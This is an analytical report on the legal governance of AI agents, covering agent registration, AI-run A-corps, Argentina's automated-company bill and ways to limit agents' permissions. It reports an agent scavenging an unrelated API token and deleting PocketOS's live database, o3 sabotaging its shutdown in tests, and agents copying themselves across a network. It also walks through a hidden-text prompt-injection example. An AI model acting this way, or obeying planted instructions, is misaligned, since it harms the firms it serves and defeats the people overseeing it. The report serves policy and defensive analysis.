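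Hadfield and colleagues have a good reply, which is to tie the requirement to the action. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay for something in cash. An agent could likewise need an identifier to open an account, rent AI chips or order the synthesis of biological materials, but not to book a meeting. The exact definition of an agent then matters less, because harmless programs rarely do the things that require an identifier. A bank would still have to know whether it is dealing with a person or an agent, however, so some people may have to prove that they are human.

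### Copies and agents that nobody registers

One registration may not correspond to one agent. A retailer can run a hundred copies of its refund agent, and *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) points out that somebody has to decide whether to count them as one agent or many. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record which agent a copy came from and what the copy may do, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Software could create these records automatically. The exact count matters less to an injured customer, as long as every copy can be traced to the retailer.

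Agents that never enter the register are a bigger problem. Anybody can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and build an agent without permission from a company or government. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Investigators traced that attack to OpenAI, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that a criminal could hide their link to an attack, and that an AI system acting on no person's behalf might run itself on poorly monitored computers.

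Blycha and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic made the computers on a small network trivially easy to break into, and an openly available model copied itself to all eight in four out of five trials. A register would not stop such an agent from spreading, but Blycha and colleagues argue that the agent would still need computing power, money or data, and that registered businesses could refuse to trade with it for these. As more businesses joined, an unregistered agent would have fewer to trade with. They therefore want agents registered as soon as they are created, before large numbers of unregistered ones are in use.

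This reply works best for agents that need the cooperation of banks and other regulated firms. It works less well for agents that steal computing power or use cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity check. An easier way around the register is to use a person's saved login, as many agents already do, because a website may be unable to tell the agent from the user. Amazon complained that the browser agent Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A register would make honest deployers easier to find and make dishonesty harder, but it would not list every agent in operation.

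### What registration would cost small firms

Entering a name and address in a register should be cheap, but checking other people's agents could cost more. A florist with an online shop would have to verify every agent that ordered flowers, and if mistakes carried a penalty, the cheapest response might be to block all agents. That would hurt the florist's sales and make agents less useful to everyone.

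Making checks optional or exempting small purchases would avoid this cost, and login tokens that work with existing software would reduce it. Werbach's surety bond could be harder for a small firm to afford, which is a reason to reserve it for agents that could cause large losses. Hadfield's proposal to register the most advanced AI models would require developers only to disclose information, not to meet a standard or run a particular test. A similar rule for agents would keep the burden low, but the register would then be little help in judging whether an agent was safe.

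### Whether duties on deployers would be enough

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that nobody can design a complete legal framework for agents from scratch because nobody can foresee all the complications. It recommends using agency law and updating it step by step. Hadfield and colleagues also accept that existing law on liability, property and companies can ensure accountability for what agents do without giving AI rights. A critic could conclude that deployers should be liable for their agents and that no new category is needed.

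The best reply is that registration lets injured people find a defendant. Courts can update agency law only when somebody brings a case, and liability for deployers does not help a wholesaler who cannot find the deployer. A register solves this problem whichever liability rule a country chooses, and courts can still treat agents as software.

The case for placing duties on the agents themselves is weaker. Because developers and principals create and direct agents, O'Keefe and colleagues would also require them to ensure that their agents follow the law. That duty would be the easiest for a court to enforce, since an agent has no money. A legislature could impose the same duty without calling the agent a legal actor. It could also write AI-specific rules for deployers, such as a ban on using agents that misstate customers' rights. O'Keefe replies that courts would reason better about agents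 if they could consider the agents directly, and that legal actorship leaves open whether to grant agents rights later. People who fear that companies will avoid responsibility by blaming their agents may see the possibility of later rights as a reason for caution.

Making deployers liable would not have saved the prisoner's eyesight, even if the legislature had removed the state's immunity so that he could sue. He needed an agent that would refuse to forge the note. A statute could require prisons to use only such agents, even if it gave the agents no duties of their own.

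## The case for companies run by AI agents

A legal duty on an AI agent has little force if the agent owns nothing that a court could take. Some scholars therefore propose that agents act through companies that they run. Each company would be a legal person that could own money and computing power, make contracts and be sued. Supporters expect this to make agents easier to identify and to give them something to lose. Critics expect it to help the people behind the agents avoid paying damages.

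### Electronic persons and companies without members

In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a version of the idea in a draft report on robots and civil law. In a resolution of February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Such a robot would itself be responsible for making good any damage it caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

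Law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law might already allow something similar through the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible business form. A founder sets up an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then leaves. The LLC then has no human members but can still own property and make contracts. Some states probably would not let such a company survive, because LLC laws often dissolve a company that has had no members for some time.

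Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, treated companies run by algorithms as a threat in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), LoPucki argued that such companies would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least, so the law should ban them. *How to Count AIs* instead proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run, as a way to govern agents that the law otherwise cannot tell apart.

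### Why agents are hard to count

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant, a version of Claude, creates 17 copies of itself and consults a service that runs on GPT-7. Small open-source agents examine nearby routers and exchange data with an outside mapping service. The connection improves. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the user that the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. According to the records, one version of Claude approved the route, but nobody admits to running it, and the small agents no longer exist.

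It is unclear how many agents took part. The original Claude and its copies might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory. The Claude and GPT systems came from different companies but may have worked together closely enough to count as a single agent. It is also unclear whether an agent that runs for years remains the same agent, since its developer may replace its model, its prompt and much of its memory.

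A person's body settles most such questions, but a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in several data centres. Looking inside the model does not help much either, because researchers cannot yet read its goals from the billions of numbers that make it up. Two copies may also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that might matter in law. "Thin" identity is the link between an act and the human or firm behind it. Banks establish something similar when they check who their customers are. In the internet story, thin identity would let investigators trace the approval to a user, a developer or the mapping service, and then ask whether that party had been careless. Registration could provide this link without making anything a legal person.

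"Thick" identity picks out the lasting AI unit that acted, a set of AI systems that together pursue one coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs this kind of identity because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits a murder. Walmart should pay if it encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but the law also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. They also cite an experiment in which AI trading agents developed a "pump-and-dump" strategy, driving up a share price to sell at the top, although nobody had asked them to.

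A penalty deters only if it affects those whose behaviour it is meant to change. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna can confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court takes them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI agent could resemble the twins in either case, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

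Some evidence suggests that the difference affects how models behave. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt also said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. That reading is plausible, but the added text also made the shutdown sound more final, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having other copies.

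### How an A-corp would work

In Mustafa Suleyman's example, an investor gives an agent $100,000, and the agent has to make $1 million on a retail platform. Under the proposal, the investor would first register an A-corp, disclose that she owns it and transfer the money to it. If she later sold the A-corp, the sale would take effect only when the new owner appeared in the public record.

The A-corp's lead agent would hold a private cryptographic key, a secret code for signing the A-corp's actions. The register would publish the matching public key, which anyone could use to check that a signature is genuine. Whoever held the private key could spend the A-corp's money, make its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

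The lead agent can then issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One token might let an agent compare suppliers without spending anything, and another might allow purchases of up to $100 until Friday. When an agent uses the second token to place an order, the supplier's software checks the signature and the limit, and would reject an order for $150. The supplier does not need to know which model sent the order or whether the same agent sent the last one.

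The signatures supply thin identity because, if something goes wrong, investigators can follow them from the token to the private key, and then to the A-corp and its owner.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. Arbel and colleagues would not give A-corps this defence, because the law would not recognise a separate agent inside the company. If the shop's advertising agent used a valid token to publish fake reviews, the law would treat the A-corp as having published them. The rule is simple, and victims would not have to argue about whether the agent had acted outside its job, but it would be harsh on an A-corp whose key somebody had stolen.

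### How owning assets is meant to supply thick identity

The argument for thick identity starts from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to reach any goal, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If the A-corp holds those resources, a court order to pay damages makes the agent's goal harder to reach. The lead agent therefore has reason to avoid breaking the law and to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

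Suppose one copy of Claude holds an A-corp's private key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for a share of control. The first copy cannot be sure that the second won't spend the money on the wrong ticket, so it might at first let the second only look up the price of a car to the airport, and extend its powers if that goes well. Arbel and colleagues add that an A-corp could reward helpers with different goals by letting them use some of its resources for their own purposes. An owner might reasonably object to paying for those purposes.

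Lead agents will sometimes trust the wrong helper. The agents inside the A-corp will then compete to spend its assets, and it will run out of money. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose agents work towards compatible goals. The law can then reward or punish the A-corp itself, so nobody outside has to count its agents or work out what they want.

This partly answers Kolt's objection that money does not motivate a program. The lead agent does not have to value money for its own sake, as long as it needs money for whatever it was trained or told to do.

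### What the incentives require of agents' goals

The incentives work only if the agent's goals last longer than the legal process. A refund agent whose task ends when it closes a complaint loses nothing if its company pays damages a year later. An agent instructed to run a shop for ten years has much more to lose. The A-corp therefore suits long-running managers better than the short-lived agents in the internet story, although a manager could control them through their tokens.

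The agent must also anticipate the penalty and change its plans. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, for example by moving work to the cloud when a computer is too slow. They have also built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. They expect the objection that this treats software as if it had desires and fears, and they reply that agents only need to behave as if they were pursuing goals. Even bacteria, they note, change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. This is a good answer to that objection. But responding to penalties spelled out in a simulation is much easier than running a real shop, where the agent would have to notice that a marketing plan was illegal and estimate the chance of getting caught.

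A third condition is that the agent cannot do better outside the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer A-corps as customers because they can enforce contracts against a registered company. Like Blycha and colleagues, they argue that a model that copied itself to a hidden server would achieve little without money. They concede that market pressure alone will not bring every agent into the system, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the agent driving it, and a money launderer prefers partners who do not ask questions. They would eventually make A-corps compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, perhaps starting with fields such as finance and healthcare.

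Even then, the incentives could fail if a single fraud would achieve everything an agent is aiming for, because the agent would not need the company afterwards. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-off harms among the objections to their proposal.

The selection argument is also limited, because selection could make A-corps coherent, but only courts and investigators could make them obey the law. Bankruptcy removes companies that lose money, including those whose agents work against each other, but a well-organised A-corp that commits fraud without getting caught will grow. AI safety researchers also usually see an agent's tendency to acquire resources as a danger. Arbel and colleagues want to use that tendency to make agents obey the law, but an agent trying to keep its assets also has a reason to hide them.

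### Argentina's bill on automated companies

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI agents, as part of a plan to replace the country's 1972 companies law. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) describes two new forms. A *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, is a company of any existing type that runs its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and does not need employees for its ordinary operations. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) operates wholly or partly on its own, using rules written in software and records shared across a computer network.

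An automated company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would also be liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents cause.

The proposal depends on people more than its publicity suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. But according to legal analyses of the draft, even the DAO would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, who would have unlimited liability for obligations the DAO took on at its formation. That liability would protect the first creditors, but not necessarily a customer harmed by the company's agents years later.

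President Javier Milei and the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan in the *Financial Times* in June. According to Abel's summary, they began with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. They argued that limited liability released the potential of capitalism, and that the Industrial Revolution needed new company law as much as new machines. They concluded that AI needs new legal forms too, along with low taxes and freedom from premature regulation. The comparison supports the claim that company law can encourage investment, but it is weaker support for leaving the new companies unregulated, since Abel also notes that the Dutch company took part in the slave trade.

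The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied within days that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answered in an article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog that agents will enter those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do so anonymously or through companies with traceable owners and assets. But they agreed that Argentina's bill would not achieve this, and called its naming rule "a label, not a leash." The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but without a register of keys and owners, a victim may never find out which company's agents were responsible.

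Sturzenegger defended the bill on non-human companies before a Senate committee on June 24. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes the minister as seeing no reason to think such companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that others raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the committee resumed its debate in August.

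By August 20, the government had decided to change it. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. The newspaper concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation. That may not follow, because the responsible party could be either a human or a legal person, such as another company. But Bullrich also spoke of humans being responsible, so the effect will depend on the final wording.

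As of October 2, 2026, Abel reported, the bill was still in committee. Its status in December is unclear.

### Companies with too little to lose

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the best-known objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), written in response to the European Parliament's proposal. They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, since legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that the law can give to almost anything. But they argue against doing so, because people would use such entities to shield themselves from liability and victims might have no effective way to hold the entities to account. Diamantis's later proposal to treat algorithms as a corporation's employees avoids this problem by leaving liability with the corporation.

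An A-corp with $10,000 in assets might take a risk that could cause $1 million of harm. It can lose at most $10,000, so most of the possible harm has no effect on its incentives. If its owner has taken out the profits each month, the victim recovers very little. The leverage that Arbel and colleagues count on weakens as the company's assets shrink.

A legislature could require a minimum amount of capital, but an amount that is ample for a small online shop would be trivial for a company that trades shares. Compulsory insurance could adjust better to the risk, since an insurer can charge more for a dangerous business or demand better controls. Most countries already require drivers to have insurance for the same reason. But an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy, and it would have few records of past losses to help it set a sensible price for a new kind of company.

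Arbel and colleagues rely mainly on existing rules that let a court hold an owner liable for a company's obligations, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. A court may do this when an owner has given a company too little capital, mixed its money with personal funds or used it to hide a fraud. Even without veil piercing, owners are liable for wrongful acts they order, and people are liable for carelessly building a harmful AI system. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps.

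A New York case they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), shows how far courts may fall short of this. A taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with just two cabs and the minimum insurance required by law. The pedestrian argued that this structure was a fraud on the public. New York's highest court held that small assets and minimum insurance were not enough to make the owner personally liable, and that raising the minimum was up to the legislature.

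Agents could create companies much faster than a taxi owner could. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, and observe that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T has a reputation and a national network to protect, and somebody who wants to avoid liability would probably act more like the taxi owner.

Making owners pay for all the harm their agents cause, including harm no owner could have prevented, could lead owners to use the agents less, give them safer tasks or buy more insurance. It would also compensate victims. Arbel and colleagues argue that liability for unpreventable harm would not deter anything, but they say they are "not dogmatists about limited liability" and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Starting with full liability for owners, or with insurance that matches the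 likely harm, would be safer, though fewer people would then volunteer to set up an A-corp.

### The need for a human officeholder

Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons have always relied on human officeholders. This raises a different objection, which more capital would not answer. In India, for example, a Hindu deity can own a temple's land, but a human manager looks after the land and can go to court for the deity. A court can replace a manager who steals the temple's income.

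An A-corp has human owners, but a shareholder may not know why the company cancelled an order or where it keeps its records. Ordinary companies also have directors and managers, who can answer such questions under oath and who risk prison if they destroy evidence. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human.

Supporters of A-corps can reply that signed records would often be better evidence than a manager's memory, and that a court could revoke a key faster than it could replace a board. The records would show which token authorised a payment but not why the lead agent made it, and they would not help if the agents ignored a court order while the owner was abroad. The simplest answer is to require each A-corp to have a human officer who can stop its agents and must answer to courts. A-corps would keep the register, the keys and the separate assets,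 and would lose only the ability to operate without any people.

Such an officer could easily become a person who signs papers for a fee without understanding what the agents do. To prevent this, the law would have to give the officer real access to the agents and some personal liability for failing to use it. Bullrich's amendment goes partway by asking for a competent person to control the automated systems.

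### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to artificial intelligence, along with animals, parts of the environment and inanimate objects. In 2023, North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person. In 2024, Utah prohibited its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

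These laws would clearly prevent a court from treating an agent itself as an electronic person. They may not prevent an A-corp, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only run it. Wyoming and Tennessee already let DAOs register as legal entities. Arbel and colleagues consider A-corps a modest step from those laws, although they would avoid the anonymity that DAOs often allow.

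A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. It would leave responsibility for any harm with the people who develop, own or use them.

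## Whether an agent's actions can be limited in advance

Everyone in this debate wants some limits on what an agent can do, but they disagree about how much those limits can achieve. If a firm can decide in advance which actions an agent may take, it can rely mainly on access controls, and a bad decision by the agent does little harm. If the agent needs wide access to be useful, the firm has to trust its decisions, which strengthens the case for probation, supervision and legal duties. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 provides evidence for both sides.

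### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, which rents out servers and storage. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them, when a login did not match what the system expected. Instead of reporting the problem, the agent tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.

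To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's server carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

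Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which quotes Crane's announcement of April 27. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

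### A failure of permissions or of judgement

Supporters of the software view can treat this as a plain permissions failure. A faulty script with the same token could have sent the same command. Another Railway customer lost a volume on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway has since extended that delay to the API, so the same mistake would now be easy to undo.

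Crane mostly agrees with this reading. The post calls for tokens with narrower powers, backups stored separately, and confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. It describes written instructions to a model as "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. But Abdelwahab does not describe any token that allows only one kind of operation, so even the narrowest token that could change the live site's domains might also have been able to delete the site's data.

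On the other side of the argument, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It went looking for a token that nobody had given it for this job, and it did not check which data the volume held. A contractor who found a colleague's key in a drawer would normally ask before using it to empty a storeroom. Abdelwahab argues similarly on Railway's behalf that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift.

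Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This fits the known facts, but models' explanations can be wrong, so the "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence than a log. The more useful part of the reply is a quoted rule that prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a program that enforced the rule's exact wording would have allowed it, even though a sensible engineer would see that the reason for the rule still applied.

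The permissions reading is the better guide to prevention, because the 48-hour delay works whatever the agent's reasons. But limiting permissions requires a firm to find its own mistakes first, and Crane did not know that the token could delete data. An agent that searches for credentials can use any forgotten key it finds, so least privilege has to cover every file the agent can read as well as the access the firm meant to give it.

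PocketOS may not be an isolated case. In October 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

### Narrow tools and whole computers

Desai and Riedl's argument for interfaces works best when an agent has only a few tools. If the retailer's refund agent has one tool, which takes an order number and an amount, the agent can enter the wrong values but cannot use the tool to open the payroll.

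An agent that works in a browser is much harder to limit this way. If an employee has logged in, the agent can reach every page and press every button that the employee can. The website receives clicks and typed text, much as it would from a person. It can still refuse a payment above the employee's limit, but it can't apply a lower limit to the agent unless it can tell the two apart.

Few agents make it easy for websites to identify them. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, seven published stable technical details that let a website recognise them, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. If more agents did this, a bank could let a customer's agent read statements but not add a payee, even though the customer can do both.

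Access to a computer's command line weakens limits further, because the agent can read files, write its own programs and contact other servers. Railway had built a narrower route for agents, with predefined tools and short-lived tokens, using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this route makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent did not need the route, because it had a command line and had found a working token on the computer.

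The firm can instead restrict what the whole computer can access. In a sandbox with no stored passwords and no connection to Railway, the agent could not have changed the live data even if it had formed the same bad plan. But a coding agent often needs the internet to download software, and someone will eventually want its work to reach customers. Each connection added to make the agent more useful also gives it another way to cause harm.

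The agents that Staufer and colleagues describe differ in how tightly their actions are limited. HubSpot's Breeze agents mostly act on a company's own databases and tools, which limits their effects outside the company. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, acts on other people's websites and, once started, continues without asking the user for approval. ChatGPT Agent falls between them because it can use websites directly but runs on a separate virtual computer with restricted network access and asks before making a purchase.

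### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

PocketOS had no attacker to deal with. With prompt injection, an attacker can cause similar damage on purpose.

The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the web pages, emails and files that the agent opens all as text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart, so a well-built database will store a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model has no equally firm boundary between the two. Training makes a model more likely to follow its user than a stranger's web page, but does not guarantee that it will.

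For instance, a customer might send the refund agent a complaint that includes, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system reading it to approve the largest possible refund and email the customer list to an outside address. A clerk would not notice the instruction, and would ignore it if it were visible. The agent receives it with the rest of the complaint and may act on it.

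Staufer and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this kind that security researchers found in Comet in 2025. Comet could treat the content of a malicious page as commands, and a specially written web address could make it extract data from services the user had connected. Two of the five browser agents in the index had documented prompt injection vulnerabilities. Of the 30 products overall, eight had known security incidents or reported concerns.

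Testers can measure how often such attacks succeed, but a low percentage can be misleading. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also change their wording after each failure. A test result means little unless the testers report how many attempts they allowed and whether the attacks changed after failures.

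Because some attempts will probably get through, the retailer should also limit what a deceived agent can do. It could stop the refund agent from emailing anyone except the customer who complained, and cap each refund at $100. It would also need a daily cap, or an attacker could collect $100 many times.

This solution suits the refund agent because it needs few permissions. A browser agent's job is to read strangers' pages and then act in the user's accounts, so removing either ability would make it much less useful. The user can require approval for payments and logins, but a false sentence in an email or a change to a shared document may not trigger either check.

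### What developers disclose

A firm that wants to rely on limits needs to know which ones a product has. Staufer and colleagues searched for public information about these limits up to the end of 2025 and found little.

| Safeguard or test | Products with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Built-in limits on the tools' permissions and actions | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
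| A sandbox or separate virtual machine | 9 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

In the index, 135 of the 240 entries on safety questions had no public information. Nine products had no documented guardrails. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents often offered safeguards that the customer had to switch on.

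These figures measure disclosure rather than safety. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so the products may have safeguards that are not publicly documented. But buyers cannot rely on safeguards they do not know about. The shortage of reports on whole agents is particularly unhelpful because a test of Claude Opus 4.6 alone would not have revealed that a token on PocketOS's computer could delete the company's database.

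### Longer tasks and step-by-step approval

A firm that cannot set an agent's permissions in advance can have a person approve each action. This approval becomes harder as agents take on longer tasks.

The usual measure of task length comes from the evaluation organisation METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones they complete. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where that chance is 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent runs unattended for two hours.

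Horizons have grown too quickly for METR's tests to keep up. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

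Suppose a 16-hour task takes an agent 500 actions, and a person needs 15 seconds to read and approve each one. Approving them all would take just over two hours and interrupt the person 500 times. Most of the actions would be harmless, so the person would probably start approving them without reading them. Anthropic has already made an automated check the default for many users of Claude Code, instead of approval of each action.

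Requiring approval for only the riskiest actions is more practical. This could have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent's command contained the word "volumeDelete". But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so an approver who assumed it belonged to the staging environment might have agreed. A delay like Railway's suits long tasks better, since the agent can keep working while a person has time to object. A delay works for deletions, less well for urgent payments, and not at all for information that has already reached an outsider.

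A firm can also check the finished work instead of the steps. This is easiest in software, where METR's horizons are longest, because tests can show whether a program works. It is harder where success depends on judgement, and models are weaker there too. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

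The horizons may also be shorter on real work. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, firms should be slower to let agents work alone than the headline figures suggest.

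Neither set of figures measures how often agents cause damage. An agent can fail a task harmlessly by giving up, or complete it but delete something along the way. METR also does not report horizons at 99% reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks. A firm might want even higher reliability before giving an agent access to a live database.

### Evidence that would settle the question

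The most direct test would give the same agents the same real jobs, once with narrow tools that have fixed limits and once with a browser and a command line. If the agents finished nearly as much work with the narrow tools and did far less damage, firms could rely mainly on permissions. Some of the jobs would have to require discretion. An agent running a small shop, as one did in Anthropic's Project Vend, has to decide which discounts to give even when its permitted actions are listed in advance.

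Incident reports could help if investigators established in each case which limit would have prevented the harm, whether the firm could reasonably have known to set it, and whether it would also have blocked the agent's proper work. The PocketOS case suggests relying on permissions, although there is some doubt about what Crane could have known. The case of the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails suggests relying on judgement, because an agent needs permission to delete emails in order to tidy an inbox. Two cases cannot show which kind is more common, and investigators would also need to know how many agents ran without trouble.

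To check for prompt injection, testers should attack finished products with their limits switched on, adapt their attacks over many attempts, and measure how much money or data they could take. Tight limits may make a model safe enough even if it often follows hidden instructions, and a model that rarely follows them may still be dangerous if it has access to a company's bank account.

Researchers need a different experiment to test step-by-step approval. They could plant harmful commands at various points in a long task and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers stop a harmful command at step 10 but approve one at step 400, a firm should not count their approval as a limit on the agent.

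## What experiments show about managing agents as staff

Supporters of the employee view want firms to supervise agents the way managers supervise people, using methods such as job descriptions and gradually widened authority. Whether these methods work depends partly on how people behave when they supervise something their firm calls an employee, and on whether roles, procedures and managers change what the agents do. Different experiments address these two questions, and the answers differ.

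### How the employee label affects human supervisors

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied people who supervise AI agents. Wiles is a business professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the consultancy BCG's research institute. They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. The practice was most common in large firms and in technology and finance.

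An "AI employee" in this sense often runs on the same technology as any other agent. Wiles and colleagues imagine one called Heath Ledger, which has a job title in the accounts department and gets monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and chases missing documents, but a human manager must approve every payment.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors that the researchers had planted in five documents, which were job descriptions for the HR managers and budget documents for the finance managers. Everyone in a field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied who they said had written them. One group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3,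 an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

The main measure of a manager's review was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors the manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. For example, suppose a set of documents contains 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of which are real errors. The manager has caught 35% of the errors, and 70% of the flags are correct, so the F1 score is about 47 out of 100.

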